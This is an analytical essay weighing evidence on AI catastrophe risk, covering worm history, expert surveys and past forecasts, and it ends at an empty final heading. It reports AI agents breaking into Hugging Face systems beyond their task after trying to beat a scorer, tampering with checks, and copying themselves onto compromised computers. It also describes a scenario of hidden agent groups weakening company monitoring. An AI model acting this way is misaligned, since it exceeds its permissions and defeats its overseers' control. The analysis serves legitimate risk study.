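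OpenAI also reports that the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. If the figure is accurate, it supports Boudry's view that people can breed and manage such systems. But it comes from preliminary experiments that OpenAI ran itself after the event, and the company has an obvious interest in reporting such a drop.

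### Two readings of the record

Boudry had already pointed out that decades of computer viruses had not caused a catastrophe, and in a reply to a reader he calls viruses and worms a "decades-long natural experiment in self-propagating software". He accepts that a few escaped AI systems might steal computing power and hide their activity, but he thinks an entire industry would hunt them, in a permanent arms race that neither side wins.

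The record supports Boudry much more on spreading than on evolution. Society carried on even though defenders failed to stop Slammer, lost track of thousands of Conficker infections and needed days to deal with Shai-Hulud. Boudry writes in the same reply that viruses have been "constantly mutating", but he and Friederich had earlier said that most computer viruses have no source of mutations. Iliopoulos and colleagues explain why the apparent exceptions change only their appearance. Since almost none of these programs could evolve, their history provides little evidence about what would happen if one could.

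Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, explains why the incident worries her in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), stressing that she speaks only for herself. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, but found a large, organised group. Compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months before, the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be *capable* of keeping a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. She considers it plausible that the group could then draw in newer models, weaken the monitoring, and gradually gain control of the company's work.

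The percentage is an impression, and it measures progress along a path that nobody has travelled. Her account of the path matters more, because it avoids the obstacle that Boudry relies on. A worm has to steal its computers from people who want to use them for something else. A hidden group inside an AI company would run on computers that the company keeps powered, repaired and supplied with better models. Antivirus firms have spent four decades learning to catch intruders from outside, and their success says little about a program whose owner is paying for it to run. (Estep expects owners to do the same for models that are not hiding anything.)

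The July agents never came close to establishing a lasting hidden presence, which counts against Cotra's argument. By her own account, they were not trying hard to hide from people, though she infers from their skill that they easily could have hidden. OpenAI also stopped them within days of realising what they were. Going from the goal of beating a scorer to the goal of staying hidden long-term is a large step, and the incident gives no direct evidence that any agent has taken it.

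More years of the same record would not settle the disagreement. Self-spreading software caused no civilisational disaster in the 38 years from Morris's worm to 2026. But even if it had a fixed 7.6 percent chance of causing one each year, 38 years would still pass without one one time in twenty. There were thousands of separate outbreaks in that time, so the chance per outbreak must be very small, but that applies to future programs only if they resemble the old ones.

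It also doesn't separate the strength of the defences from the intentions of the attackers. Civilisation survived worms such as Slammer and Conficker partly because nobody was using them to attack it. Slammer could have carried instructions to erase every database it reached, and Moore and colleagues thought that a harmful payload or a more popular target would have made its effects far more severe. Conficker's creators had millions of computers and used them to sell fake antivirus software.

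The record also excludes anything nobody noticed. People noticed Slammer because it jammed the internet, but Moore and colleagues pointed out that a worm that stopped searching for new targets after ten minutes could have remained undetected on 75,000 computers, many of which nobody would ever have identified. The evidence about AI agents has the same gap, since METR could not rule out that it had missed better-disguised cases of tampering.

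In all the worm outbreaks, people also did the adapting on both sides. Conficker's creators and the coalition fighting it each needed weeks to answer the other's moves. The July agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Defenders can use AI systems as well, and Boudry expects them to. Four decades of contests between human opponents cannot show which side would gain more from the extra speed.

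## Surveys of experts, and studies of why they disagree

Worms and laboratory tests show what programs have done, but the dispute is mostly about programs that nobody has built yet, so researchers have asked experts how likely they think a disaster is. The answers range from zero to about 50%, and much of that variation comes from who was asked and how the question was worded.

### A rating of zero

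The most reassuring answer comes from Humanoids 2000, a robotics conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Arguing against Joy, Brown and Duguid write that experts there rated the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings" on a scale of zero to five, and that their collective rating was zero. They cite a New York Times article of 12 September 2000, "Can Robots Rule the World? Not Yet," but do not say how many experts responded or whether zero was the average or the most common answer. The poll was probably informal, since neither the university's report, MIT News' *Experts on humanoid robots discuss their creations' future* (2000), nor the conference timetable, Humanoids2000's *Program and Papers* (2000), mentions it.

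The scale had only six points, so an answer of zero may have been less extreme than it sounds for a question that said "eventually" and set no deadline. If five meant certainty and the steps were equal, each step was worth 20 percentage points, and somebody who thought the chance was 5 percent would have had to round it down to zero. In later surveys, 5 percent counts as a sign of concern.

The conference attendees were experts in building robots, and the sessions covered subjects such as walking, learning and communicating with people. They knew how poorly robots worked in 2000. That knowledge is good evidence about the next few years but much weaker evidence about what would happen "eventually". Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, said in his opening talk that "we're probably completely wrong" about how people would use robots in 20 years.

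Brooks (2000) argued in *People are Morphing into Machines* that robots would never take over from people, because people were turning into machines and nobody would be left to take over from. Someone who agreed could rate displacement at zero and still expect humans as we know them to disappear.

Five months before the conference, a Stanford symposium discussed a similar question, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* According to Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), Douglas Hofstadter organised it, and the speakers included Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy. One speaker also gave a figure of "essentially zero", but for the possibility of stopping the technologies that Joy feared. Neither event brought together a fair sample of experts.

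Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* mentions a more recent vote, at a debate where 80 percent of 3,000 people who work in robotics said that robots would not replace human workers soon. This vote doesn't update the MIT poll, because it was about jobs and the near future. A roboticist could vote with the majority and still expect machines to displace humanity eventually.

### The AAAI panel

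In 2008–09, Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its members met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009 and published a summary of their discussions, without probability estimates. They were generally sceptical about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines at an accelerating pace. They still wanted more research on how to check the behaviour of complex systems.

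The panel also came closer to the subject of self-replication than many later surveys have. Participants noted that some computer viruses could evade every attempt to eliminate them, and called this "cockroach intelligence". They evidently thought that a program could be very hard to get rid of without being clever or threatening civilisation. However, a summary of the panel's general view doesn't show how many members disagreed, and the panel met before anyone had built a modern language model.

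### Forecasters and AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies ways to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, who had a proven record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease. They made numerical forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams. FRI rewarded them for both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

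| Event caused by AI before 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 percent of humans die within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of argument did not close the gap. Individual answers differed much more than the medians. Among superforecasters and experts together, the fifth percentile for extinction by AI was about one in a million and the ninety-fifth was 37 percent, and that leaves out seven people who answered exactly zero. (The superforecasters' records came mostly from questions about the next year or two, which matters for how far to trust them on 2100.)

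FRI also runs a continuing panel of AI experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the panel's median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. If that happened, the median expert thought the likely date was 2050. AGI here meant AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

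That spring, FRI also asked for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least 10 percent of the world's people. Bloomberg, in an article published in Greek by Insider.gr, calls FRI's polls the best attempt it knows of to predict such things. It says AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but considers the odds worryingly high. FRI's question was about a slightly different danger, since a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive. Someone could consider such a disaster fairly likely without expecting machines to displace humans.

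### How wording moves the answer

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has run the largest surveys. Its *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, whose 2,778 respondents had all published in leading AI journals or conferences.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes AI Impacts' main question about catastrophe, which was how likely progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The median was 10 percent for a second version of the question, which covered only extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI.

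These answers are inconsistent as probabilities, because AI can't be more likely to cause a disaster through loss of control than to cause one at all. Different people answered the two versions, so individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves. The mention of control probably made people picture a specific scenario, which makes an event feel more likely. The 5 and 10 percent figures are therefore rough impressions, and a difference of a few points between two surveys may mean very little.

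Another common figure comes from a third question in the same survey. Respondents imagined that AI could outperform humans at all tasks, and divided 100 percentage points among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10 percent chance. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives a range of 37.8 to 51.4 percent. A writer could truthfully report that a minority or a majority of these researchers saw a serious danger, depending on which question they cited.

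The latest AI Impacts results came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered the survey in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the median answer to the main question rose from 5 to 10 percent. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent, so the doubled median may overstate how much concern grew in a year. People tend to give round numbers, and when many answers are 5 and many are 10, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

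Wording has an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI will arrive. In the 2024 round, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When asked when every *occupation* would be automated, they gave 2098. The 56-year gap is hard to explain because occupations consist of tasks, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not fully understand it either. Readers could therefore come away from the same survey with very different ideas of how fast experts expect change, depending on which question they see.

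In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about a danger closer to evolving machines. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 percent thought it highly plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would become a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 percent thought it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5 percent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. These answers are compatible, because a person can call a danger plausible and still think it will probably not happen. Self-improvement is also a different ability from self-replication. A company could use an AI system to design a better one while keeping every copy on its own computers.

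Press reports can also present results differently. According to Playtech's headline, almost 40 percent of the researchers want to slow the development of advanced AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same poll, reports that more than half favour slowing or stopping it. Both can be right, because the second figure combines two answers. Even if Cybernews had picked its 103 researchers at random, a figure like 30 percent could be off by about nine points either way by chance alone.

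### Who gets the question and who answers it

The choice of respondents matters even more than the wording. The table compares answers to broadly similar questions.

| Respondents | Date of answers | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in FRI's tournament | 2022 | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment by AI, no deadline | 5% |
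| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a public event at Harvard | Late 2025 or early 2026 | Much the same as the 2023 question | 40–60% |

The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives as one likely reason for their high answers. The paper also mentions changes to the question and more than two years of progress in AI since the 2023 survey.

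The AI safety leaders were attending a summit on existential risk. In the discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a reader worried that essays circulated beforehand had influenced their answers. The reply was that many had probably completed the survey before reading the essays, and had long held views on the subject. That addresses the worry about the essays, but someone who thought AI was harmless would be unlikely to attend such a summit.

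AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting everyone who has published in certain places, but it can't control who replies. For the 2024 round, it sent 19,874 invitations, and about a tenth of the researchers answered. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Across all three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent.

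Suppose 13 percent of researchers who hold that view reply to the invitation, compared with 8 percent of the rest. The 51 percent among the replies would then correspond to only about 39 percent of all the researchers invited. If the two response rates were swapped, so that the less worried researchers replied more often, the true share would be about 63 percent. The overall response rate is about 10 percent in both cases, so readers cannot tell from it whether the replies are biased or in which direction.

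AI Impacts thinks the invitations also probably underrepresented staff at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less of their work. This could matter a lot for questions about speed. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. Company researchers have better information because they see unpublished systems, but they have also chosen to work at companies that expect AI to be enormously powerful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a similar problem with the whole profession, since people who are optimistic about a field's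 potential are more likely to join it.

Estimates from individual insiders are harder still to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several:

- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than a 10 percent chance of extinction within the next decade.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 percent, with no stated deadline.
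- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years, on the condition that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Someone could accept all three figures without contradiction. For instance, a person who puts the risk at 70 percent without regulation may put the overall risk much lower if they think regulation is likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is often quoted as giving a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction.

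Irving gave his estimate in a series of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, which also ran the hacking and replication tests. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, says Palisade acknowledges that its sample is unrepresentative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were more likely to agree. The interviews help explain why some insiders are worried, but they are not a sound basis for estimating how many are.

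### What a median hides

A median is the middle answer, so the answers above and below it can spread further apart without changing it. If 100 experts all say 10 percent, the median is 10 percent. It is also 10 percent if 45 say 1 percent, ten say 10 percent, and 45 say 50 percent, even though those experts are deeply split.

The real surveys look more like the second group. In the 2024 round, 49 percent of researchers gave a probability below 10 percent, 25 percent said 10 to just under 25, and 26 percent said 25 or more. The mean was 18.2 percent. If the lowest group averaged 3 percent and the middle one 12 percent, the highest must have averaged about 53 percent. The survey would then include several hundred researchers who think a disaster is more likely than not, or nearly so, and a larger number who think it is unlikely.

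Reporting the mean instead does not solve the problem, because a few very high answers pull it up. A mean of 18 percent matches neither group's view. Reporting the spread is better, as Portfolio does by giving the shares of answers above 10 and 25 percent, because it at least lets readers see that there is a disagreement to explain.

### Twenty-two people look for a question that would settle it

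In a project published in 2024, FRI tried to explain the disagreement by bringing together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. All the concerned participants were experts in a relevant field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups discussed the probability that, before 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover.

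| Group | Median before discussion | Median after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

Each group moved slightly towards the other, but the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the other group's. The participants had spent many hours on each other's arguments, so unfamiliarity with them is unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

The people who disagreed most about AI risk also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the strongest they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would find evidence that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This is the most direct question about self-replication in any of these studies.

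But FRI calculated that learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. Each forecaster estimates how likely the evidence is to appear, and how likely catastrophe is if it does and if it doesn't. The forecaster's overall estimate has to be the average of those two estimates of catastrophe, weighted by the probability of each result.

| Forecaster | Chance that the evidence appears | Catastrophe if it does | Catastrophe if it does not | Overall estimate |
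|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 60% | 22% | 17% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 20% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.12% |

If the evidence appears, both estimates rise and the gap between them widens from 19.9 to 21.6 points. If it does not appear, both fall and the gap narrows to about 17. With a 40 percent chance of the evidence appearing, halfway between the two forecasters' figures, the average gap afterwards is 18.8 points, about one point less than at the start. The evidence would more than triple the sceptic's estimate, so she is not being stubborn, but her estimate starts so low that tripling it adds few percentage points.

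Palisade's tests in May 2026 answered part of the real question. AI models made working copies of themselves on computers they had broken into, and copies of those copies, although the targets had almost no defences. The tests did not show an agent holding on to resources while people tried to shut it down. A sceptic from the 2024 project could reasonably treat them as half of the evidence and still think a catastrophe very unlikely, because many steps lie between a copied model and the end of humanity.

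The two groups disagreed more about the long term than about the next few years. The sceptics tended to expect powerful AI to arrive later and society to have more time to adapt. They also wanted stronger evidence before accepting an argument about events that had never happened. The concerned group gave more weight to the argument and thought people would struggle to control systems more capable than themselves.

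When FRI asked about a much longer period and a wider range of harms, the groups gave similar forecasts. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through a large fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. Much of their disagreement over 2100 was about how soon and how completely things could go wrong.

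The project had only 22 participants, and FRI chose them because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common either view is. It is better evidence that intelligent people can exchange arguments at length and still disagree widely.

### Do experts disagree because some have not read the arguments?

Severin Field offered a different explanation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) He surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10 percent replied. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives six of the statements.

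| Statement | Share who agree | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate the catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
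| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in one see AI as a controllable tool, doubt that it will have goals of its own, and think they can switch it off. People in the other see it as an agent that may resist control, more like a species than a piece of software.

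In the individual rows, the three professions almost agree about whether drives for self-preservation will emerge, which is the point Boudry and Hendrycks argue about most. They differ far more about whether people can turn the machines off. Many of these researchers seem to expect machines to have some drive to survive but still feel fairly safe, because they trust that people can shut the machines down. Brown and Duguid likewise relied on people's ability to disconnect a network or shut down a computer.

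Field argues that much of the scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. In his survey, 63 percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (In his abstract, Field says that just 21 percent had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

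This evidence is weaker than it looks. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and denying that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, so differences in familiarity account for roughly 5 percent (0.23 squared) of the variation in that belief. The safety researchers alone could produce much of this correlation, since they know the terms and are very worried. Every average in their column is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that there were only seven of them.

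Worry could also lead people to read about AI safety, rather than the reading causing the worry. And people can understand an argument without knowing its name. Half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most of them barely knew the term for the standard argument that it would.

Field's survey included a small test of his explanation. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the statements again. One text came from Joy's 2000 essay, another from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and a third from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*. The fourth was a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field could not rule out chance as the cause.

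If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, a good text should have had some effect. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the test would have missed a modest effect. A short passage is also a poor substitute for knowing a subject. The result does agree with FRI's, in which far longer discussion changed people's views very little. One respondent complained that the reading extended a trend from a few data points and treated it as a prediction, which is nearly the objection Brown and Duguid made to Joy. That respondent understood the argument and rejected its method, so a better explanation of it would probably not have helped.

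### Facts, values and the questions that mix them

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts, because people answering a survey question about "severe disempowerment" have to decide what counts as well as how likely it is. Suppose two researchers both expect AI systems to run the economy by 2100 while people live in comfort and decide little. One regards this as a catastrophe and answers 60 percent, while the other would welcome it, as Kurzweil might, and answers 2 percent. A study that compared only the two numbers would record a large disagreement about the future, even though the researchers' forecasts are identical.

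Extinction is easier to define, but an expert's estimate of its probability doesn't show how bad they think it would be. Moravec expected robots to succeed humanity and did not see that as a reason to stop building them. If he had answered one of these surveys, his high estimate would have made him look alarmed.

The table separates the main points in dispute and gives the nearest survey result for each.

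| Point in dispute | What people disagree about | Kind of dispute | Nearest survey result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to replicate | Whether AI systems can keep making working copies when people defend their computers | Empirical | FRI's concerned and sceptical forecasters chose evidence of this ability as one of their strongest cruxes |
| Presence of drives | Whether AI systems will come to protect and spread themselves without anyone intending it | Mostly empirical, though people mean different things by a "drive" | 51 percent of Field's respondents expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge |
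| Speed of change | Whether AI will advance faster than people can respond | Empirical | Researchers gave 2042 for the automation of all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, as Portfolio reports |
| Strength of defences | Whether people could find, stop or do without a system that had escaped their control | Mostly empirical, but it also depends on what people choose to prepare | 35 percent of Field's respondents agreed that people can always turn badly behaved AIs off |
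| Value of human continuity | Whether it would be bad for machines to take humanity's place, even if they had minds and flourished | Values | 57 percent of Field's respondents agreed that some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare that people should care about |

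## How past forecasts by scientists and futurists turned out

People have been predicting thinking and self-copying machines for long enough that some of the predicted dates have passed, whereas survey answers about 2100 can't be checked yet. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, expected new kinds of organism within a century. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Moravec gave dates for robots in *Mind Children* (1988), *The Universal Robot* (1991) and *Rise of the Robots*. Warwick published a short version of his argument in *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997). A blog post, *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), checks Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about computing power.

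Confident denials are also forecasts. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Brown and Duguid denied several claims about machines in their reply to Joy.

| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Due | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutherford | 1933 | Power from transforming atoms is "moonshine" | No date | Wrong within ten years |
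| I. J. Good, quoted by Vinge | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" in the twentieth century | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Moravec | 1988 | Machines reach human equivalence within forty years | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Farmer and Belin | 1990 | Artificial organisms that reproduce and evolve are likely "within fifty to a hundred years" | 2040–2090 | Not yet due |
| Farmer and Belin | 1990 | It is "quite possible" that people can read the whole human genome by 2000 | 2000 | Close, with a draft in 2000 and a nearly complete version in 2003 |
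| Moravec | 1991 | Faster computers "should make possible" reptile-like machines in the next decade | 2001 | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | People have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", and he would be surprised if it came after 2030 | 2023 and 2030 | Missed the first date, and the second is not yet due |
| Warwick | 1997 | Machines match human intelligence in the "not too distant future" | No date | Impossible to score |
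| Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 money does 20 million billion calculations a second, as many as a brain | 2019 | Missed by a factor of at least 1,000 |
| Moravec | 1999 | Robots as big as people, with lizard-like minds, do simple chores | 2010 | Missed |
| Moravec | 1999 | A freely moving machine has a human being's intellectual abilities | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Joy | 2000 | People can build machines, "in quantity", a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 | 2030 | Not yet due |
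| Joy | 2000 | Molecular electronics becomes "enormously lucrative within this decade" | 2010 | Did not happen |
| Brown and Duguid | 2001 | Simple common sense stays beyond robots "for a long time to come" | No date | Partly overtaken |

Seven of the dated forecasts have come due, counting the earliest date Vinge gave. Only the genome forecast was close. In the other six cases, the predicted events came later than forecast or not at all. But this is a small sample of famous forecasts, and people remember bold claims better than dull ones that came true. The sample also can't settle the main question, because the forecasts of artificial life and human-level robots are either undated or not yet due.

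### Dates that move

Warwick's forecasts are hard to score because reports give different dates for them. According to a bookseller's description of *March of the Machines*, robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years, which would have been 2007. Tech Monitor reports that he told a British science conference it could happen within 15 years. Salon (1999) puts it 20 to 30 years away, and The Independent gives 50 years for a computer that matches only *some* human thinking. Warwick gave no date in his own article. The dates differ partly because the reports describe different achievements, and publishers like a book to sound urgent. But because the dates run from 2007 to around the middle of the century, his supporters can always point to a forecast that has not yet failed.

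Several of these claims are also only about what "could" happen. A claim that robots could be as intelligent as humans in 15 years isn't proven wrong if they are not that intelligent by then.

According to The Independent, Warwick expected machines to copy themselves only after they could match some human thinking. But the Morris worm had already copied itself across the internet in 1988 without being able to think, so copying proved easier for software than thinking.

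Moravec was more open about changing his mind. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he described how his estimates of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence had changed.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | Machine that would provide them | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, given an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme | About ten years later |
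| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, given the effort that went into nuclear weapons laboratories | About twenty years later |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, and his predicted date for human-like robots moved from the 1980s to about 2030. The first two dates came with conditions that nobody met, so calling them simply wrong would be unfair. By the early 2000s, several supercomputers could nevertheless do more than 10 trillion operations a second, ten times what he had thought necessary in the 1970s. Robotics researchers could not get time on them, and no human-like robot appeared.

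His forecasts about robots were less accurate than those about chips. In 1991 he suggested that reptile-like machines might be possible within ten years, and in 1999 he wrote that by 2010 person-sized robots would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He was right that small robot vacuum cleaners would come first, and shops were selling them well before 2010, but the general household robot did not follow.

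Moravec was optimistic partly because an experimental vehicle had crossed the United States in 1995, driving itself more than 95 percent of the time. The last few percent took most of the work, and the public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until about 2020. Moravec knew that a mostly reliable robot could still be inadequate, because he described customers rejecting robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs.

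He was also wrong about the order in which machines would gain abilities. He expected robots to have lizard-like minds first, then mouse-like, monkey-like and finally human-like ones. Instead, computers could write essays and prove theorems before any robot could reliably tidy a stranger's kitchen. Machines with that mix of abilities still depend on people to keep them running.

### Forecasts of computing power

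Forecasts of computing power have a better reputation, and Joy's has done well so far. A million-fold increase in thirty years means a 10,000-fold increase in the first twenty. Moravec put a high-end desktop computer of 1999 at about 1,000 million instructions per second. The blog post on Kurzweil gives 11 trillion calculations per second for an expensive Apple desktop in 2019, which is 11,000 times as many. (This is a rough comparison. The two figures count different kinds of operation, and the later one depends on doing many calculations at once. By clock speed, the Apple machine managed only about 3 billion operations a second.)

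Kurzweil's forecast for 2019 was far off, even though computers had improved about as fast as Joy expected. Kurzweil's forecast required 20 million billion calculations per second, about 1,800 times what the Apple machine could do. A modest error in the growth rate can produce much of a miss like this. Moravec reported that computing power for a given price doubled every year in the 1990s, and 20 more years at that rate would have multiplied it by about a million. An 11,000-fold increase over the same period, about 95 times smaller, corresponds to doubling every 18 months.

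The other source of error is the brain, since nobody knows how many calculations match what it does.

- Farmer and Belin multiplied 10 billion neurons by 100 bits per second each, which gives 1 trillion a second.
- Moravec started with the retina. It detects edges and movement in about a million small regions, ten times a second, and he knew from robot vision that each detection takes a computer at least 100 instructions. The whole brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina's circuitry, so he scaled up and got roughly 100 trillion.
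- Kurzweil's figure was 20,000 trillion.

The highest estimate of the brain's computing power is 20,000 times the lowest. Farmer and Belin were not much worried by such errors because they expected computing power to grow a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, an estimate that was wrong by a factor of 1,000 would shift the predicted date by only twenty years. That is a fair point about the long run, but twenty years is a large error for someone who wants to know whether a danger will arrive in their lifetime.

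The 2019 desktop had already passed Farmer and Belin's estimate of the brain's computing power, some years before their predicted date of about 2025. It was still far below Kurzweil's estimate.

Farmer and Belin also thought that software would be much harder to predict than hardware. They expected artificial life to emerge fully by the middle of this century if it needed only a few conceptual breakthroughs, but possibly much later if it needed a long series of specialised discoveries. The missing capabilities they listed included learning from experience, writing other programs and pursuing goals in poorly specified environments. AI agents now do all of these to some degree, so the forecast looks better in 2026 than it would have in 2010. However, they were forecasting a population of programs that evolves freely outside a laboratory, and as far as anyone knows, none exists yet.

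### Confident denials

Rutherford had good reason for his denial, because the experiments of his day used far more energy than they released. But he treated the methods he knew as the only ones possible. Nobody had discovered fission when he spoke, and in December 1942 physicists in Chicago used it to start the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

Only seven years later, Langer made the opposite mistake about the same technology when he promised every household its own atomic power.

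Brown and Duguid used Langer as a warning, but some of their own statements about machines have aged badly. They mocked natural language processing as "forever-just-around-the-next-corner" and wrote that a robot as chatty as C-3PO in *Star Wars* lay well beyond machines. That was true in 2001, but by the end of 2022 anyone with an internet connection could hold a fluent conversation with a computer. Denials without dates are hard to judge, because it is unclear whether 21 years counts as "a long time." Their record on common sense is mixed, because today's models answer everyday questions well, while robots still struggle with everyday objects.

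Brown and Duguid argued that people learn to speak and think through their social lives, and that robots could not catch up without a social life of their own. This reasoning failed because language models could be trained on an enormous amount of text written by people who had one. Brown and Duguid also thought that artificial life would remain mainly a metaphor until machines could do things like hold a debate or survive a committee meeting. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 shared methods and coordinated through tens of thousands of messages, so machines can now do at least some of the group work a committee requires.

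They quoted another denial, apparently with approval, from a supporter of genetically modified food, who had told the New York Times that "Food Biotech is dead" and that almost none of its potential was left. European shoppers remained hostile, but the industry had only slowed, and farmers elsewhere went on to plant far more of these crops than they had in 2001.

### Marking Kurzweil's predictions

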